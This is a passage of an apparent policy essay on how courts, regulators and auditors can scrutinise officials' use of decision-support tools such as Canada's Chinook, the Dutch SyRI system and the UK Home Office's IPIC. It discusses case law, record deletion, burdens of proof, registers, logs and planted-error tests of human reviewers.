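A claim of fettering has the same weakness, because the applicant must show that the officer did not judge for herself. The fullest attempt to show this was in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), a Federal Court case. An officer had refused a study permit to Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian whom a Canadian university had accepted for a master's degree in management. Mehrara's lawyers pointed out that the officer had not produced Chinook's manuals, and that the officer's sworn statement closely resembled another officer's. They also estimated how little time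 the officer could have spent on the file.

Justice Michael Battista called all this speculative. The same government lawyer might have drafted both statements, and the estimate rested on assumptions that the government disputed. He also refused to drop the legal presumption that an official has considered all the evidence before her because, he reasoned, officials would then have to discuss every document in every file.

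He set the refusal aside anyway. The officer had written that she could not see why a self-employed woman would want to study, but Mehrara's study plan explained that her business had stopped and that she needed management skills to start another. The officer also thought that Mehrara's ties to Iran were weaker because her son would travel with her, but did not explain why leaving her husband behind would not maintain those ties.

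Justice Grammond had overturned two study-permit refusals on similar grounds in 2023. In *Safarian*, he accepted stock phrases in principle, provided the court could tell that the officer had thought about the facts. In *Khosravi*, he did not know whether Chinook had caused the officer to overlook the study plan, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

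Judges have not become more receptive to complaints about the software itself. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman found it suspicious that her relatives received nearly the same reasons as she did. The judge thought different reasons would have been more worrying, since the family had relied on the same documents. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook. The judge added that an applicant needs "clear evidence" before its use raises a question of fairness. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that applicants may have to hire technical experts to meet this standard. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviewed the cases in July 2026 and found that the court had never held the use of Chinook unfair in itself.

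Applicants therefore do best to compare what they sent with the reasons they received, which requires no knowledge of the software. This protects people from careless refusals, but it is a poor test of whether a person decided. In 2023, the officers' stock phrases were the best clue that nobody had considered Mehrara's workshop, her degree and her husband. A current language model could write a refusal that discussed all three, and she would no longer have that clue.

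An applicant who wins a challenge also gets only a new decision by a different officer. In December 2025 CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, wrote to Canada's immigration department (IRCC) that officers were refusing a growing number of applications again on identical grounds after the first refusal was set aside. Justice Grant referred to the letter in *Kumar v. Canada* (2026).

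### The records that IRCC deletes every day

IRCC keeps no copy of what Chinook displays. It cites privacy, since a copy would be a second database of personal information. The court in *Ocran* (2022) could have decided whether this left the official record incomplete, but it dismissed the case on other grounds. Prehar adds that the government settled many other challenges before a judge could hear them.

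In *Mehrara*, Battista found that the main database held everything in the spreadsheets except officers' working notes. He did not think a court needed the notes, since they record passing thoughts and a judge reviews the final reasons. This is sensible, because an officer who writes "looks odd, check" and then checks should be free to change her mind.

Still, unlike the main database, the deleted spreadsheet would have shown which facts the officer had in front of her when she decided. Battista thought this did not matter in Mehrara's case because the mistake was obvious from the reasons. It could matter more where Chinook displays a risk warning. Mehrara's file had none, and the officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. Battista warned that the "systematic daily deletion" of such material might not be best practice. IRCC could save what the officer saw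 of each file in the main database, which already holds nearly all the same information, so the added privacy risk would be small.

### Who should lose when the court cannot see inside

A Dutch court took the opposite approach to missing information. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined government records, such as those on tax, benefits and housing, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Human investigators then decided what to do. Civil-society groups sued, and the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them.

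In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had withheld the model, so the judges could not verify its account of how the system worked or check whether the system discriminated, and they counted this against the government. Nobody had to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged them. That would have been difficult because the law did not require the authorities to tell people they had been flagged.

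The two courts answered different legal questions. The Dutch groups challenged a whole system under a human-rights treaty that requires a government to justify intruding on private life. The Canadian applicants each challenged one refusal, and had to overcome a legal presumption that officials do their job properly. A Canadian judge could therefore agree with the SyRI ruling and still dismiss Raja's case.

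The Canadian approach has practical advantages. IRCC handles a huge number of applications, and if any applicant could demand the software's records just by mentioning the software, officers would spend much of their time answering lawyers. Courts have also long had a reason to keep officials' deliberations private, because people think more freely when nobody will read their first thoughts. And the flaws in a bad decision are often visible in the reasons given for it, as they were in Mehrara's case.

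The best argument for the Dutch approach, which puts the burden of proof on the government, is that it gives agencies good reason to keep their records. If applicants bore the burden, an agency that destroyed its records would become harder to sue. The government also knows how its tools work and can explain them far more easily than a student in Tehran can investigate them. However, a government with a fair tool and careful investigators may still lose under this rule because it cannot reveal its fraud checks. It could reduce this risk by showing the model to the judges in private.

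A court could also split the burden of proof, so that the applicant would first have to point to something odd, such as a refusal that ignores her main document, and the agency would then have to produce its records or lose the case. Battista came close to this when he wrote that if a request for documents produces nothing, the court can weigh their absence in considering whether the decision was justified. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* is less hopeful about lawsuits and advises critics to use access-to-information requests and campaign for new statutes instead.

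Access requests can be slow, though. In November 2021 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, asked the Home Office about IPIC, the department's tool for recommending enforcement action. According to Privacy International, the charity received heavily blacked-out assessments and no training materials. Privacy International asked again in October 2023 and got more only after complaining to the regulator.

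### Notice, registers and appeals

Applicants cannot question the use of a tool they don't know about. Mehrara's lawyers knew about Chinook because one line in the officer's notes mentioned it, but refused applicants do not always receive such notes. Raja received his notes only after he asked for them under the court's rules, and the judge did not find this unfair. In Britain, the Home Office gave people no information about IPIC's part in their cases, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*.

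A notice can show that an official used a tool, but not how much it influenced the official. If every letter contains the same sentence about software, applicants will learn to ignore it. A copy of what the tool displayed or recommended in their own case would be much more useful to applicants, because they could correct any errors in it.

Public registers, in which agencies list their tools, help journalists and lawyers more than individual applicants. The Home Office piloted IPIC in 2016, but the first public reference Privacy International could find was in a 2021 inspector's report. A register entry could have revealed the tool's existence years earlier, but it would not have shown how caseworkers used it, because agencies write their own entries and can truthfully state that a person has the final say.

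Registers can also miss tools that fall outside their definitions. IRCC maintains that Chinook is not AI, but Bellissimo Law Group (2026) argues that the test should be whether a system influences an officer's reasoning. After parliamentary committee reports, IRCC agreed to assess Chinook's impact, but its February 2024 briefing still gave autumn 2023 as the expected completion date.

A full appeal on the merits avoids most of these difficulties. The judge hears the evidence and decides the case again, so the applicant does not have to prove anything about the tool or the first official's state of mind. In Britain, a refused asylum seeker can usually appeal in this way. A refused visitor to Canada can only ask the Federal Court to review the decision, and the judge in Raja's case explained that it was not his role to reweigh the evidence.

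Appeals reveal wrong refusals, whatever caused them. They miss wrongful approvals, as well as wrong refusals of people who cannot find a lawyer or have no time to wait. The dressmaker, for example, would gain little from winning an appeal after her sister's wedding. If an agency's tool is usually right, the agency can also lose few appeals even though its officials confirm every recommendation without reading the applications.

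### What a log can prove

A log of which documents an official opened, and for how long, would settle some arguments that now depend on guesswork. In another Federal Court case, three entries in an applicant's file all had the time 4:47:48 pm, and none named an officer. The applicant argued that software had probably decided alone, but an officer could also have finished her work and saved all three entries at once. A log of the preceding hour would show whether an officer had been working on the file.

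Logs are better evidence that an officer neglected a document than that she read it. An officer who never opened the sister's letter did not read it, but one who had it on her screen for four minutes may have read it twice or left her desk. If an agency judges staff by their viewing times, they will soon start leaving documents open. Close monitoring may also discourage staff from overriding the tool, as electronic surveillance seems to have done among Polish job-centre clerks. As a compromise, an agency could release an individual log only when an applicant challenges that decision, and otherwise use logs to compare whole offices.

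### Two offices with the same override rate

Published override rates are easier to produce than any of the above, and a sudden fall in the rate could alert an auditor that something has changed. But an auditor can't tell from a low rate alone whether the tool is excellent or the staff are inattentive.

Two offices can override the same share of recommendations but catch very different shares of their tools' errors. Suppose each office receives 1,000 recommendations and overrides 20 of them, or 2 per cent, and all 20 overrides are right. If Office A's tool is wrong 25 times and Office B's is wrong 200 times, staff catch 80 per cent of the errors in Office A and 10 per cent in Office B. To estimate how many errors staff catch, an auditor could plant 50 recommendations that she knows to be wrong and count how many they reject.

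| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 200 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 5 | 180 |
| Expected catches among 50 planted errors | 40 | 5 |

Fifty planted errors are more than enough to tell these offices apart, but the auditor would need about 300 in each office to distinguish reliably between staff who catch 80 per cent of errors and staff who catch 70 per cent.

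Airport security services already test X-ray operators by projecting images of fake weapons onto their screens. A public agency that planted errors in its tool's recommendations would have to use closed or invented files, or intercept the decisions before they reached anyone. The errors would also have to resemble the tool's real ones, because staff who notice a wrong date of birth may still miss a lawyer's claim in another database. The method works only where the auditor knows the recommendation is wrong, so it can test whether staff notice a missing document, but not whether they are right about how much risk a country should accept.

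In random re-decision, the agency gives a random sample of finished cases to other officials, who decide them without seeing the recommendation or the first result. The agency does not need to know the correct answers. If these officials were always right, they would disagree with almost none of the recommendations that office A's staff had accepted and about 18 per cent of those that office B's staff had accepted.

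Real officials also make mistakes. If the second officials were wrong in one case out of five, they would disagree with about 20 per cent of the accepted recommendations in office A and 31 per cent in office B, a much smaller contrast. The auditor would therefore need several hundred cases, and would also need some pairs of officials who both worked without the tool to show how often colleagues disagree anyway.

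These two tests measure different things. An office could have A's excellent tool but staff who override 20 recommendations without looking at any file. Its override rate would still be 2 per cent, and re-decision would reveal little because most of its results would be right. Planted errors would immediately show that the staff weren't checking the files. The agency should care even while the tool works well, because nobody there would notice if an update broke it.

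### Inspectors and the complaint about IPIC

An agency has little reason to publish a test that its staff fail, so someone outside it should be able to order one. Inspectors can see internal records, but an inspection covers a limited period, and staff may behave better while inspectors are there. In Britain, inspectors can only recommend changes.

Data protection regulators can order changes. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to Britain's Information Commissioner about IPIC and the tool that reviewed migrants' GPS tags. It argued that human review was so thin that some decisions might be solely automated, that people received too little information, and that the tools had no clear legal basis. It wanted the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing data with both tools, or at least make it comply with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms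 used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating. More than a year later, it appears to have announced no outcome. (In the meantime, on 30 September 2026, a new body called the Information Commission replaced the Commissioner.)

An earlier complaint suggests what the regulator can achieve and how long it takes. In August 2022, Privacy International complained about a Home Office pilot that could fit GPS tags to up to 600 migrants. In March 2024, after the pilot had ended, the ICO issued an enforcement notice and a warning because the Home Office had not properly assessed the privacy risks (ICO, 2024).

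The regulator also has to choose which complaints to prioritise. It received nearly 40,000 in 2025, and since February 2026 it has sorted them by the harm they allege. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reports that two campaign groups have threatened to sue because they expect the regulator to log many complaints without investigating them. The regulator answers that sorting a complaint legally counts as investigating it. The new system considers vulnerability and the number of people affected, so the IPIC complaint should rank high, but a complaint from a single applicant who thinks a caseworker accepted a tool's recommendation too quickly may not.

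An investigation can still uncover faults that no applicant could have found. In November 2026, the regulator reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a border-control system unrelated to the tools in the complaint. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* explains that inaccurate records had led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks. Under the previous system, a dedicated team had corrected wrong records in real time. After Helios replaced that system in October 2024, the team could no longer do this, and staff had no dedicated way to report errors, although they sent the team 87 requests in the first ten days. The Home Office later introduced a reporting system, and by March 2026 staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents through it, which led to the removal of about 5,000 incorrect records.
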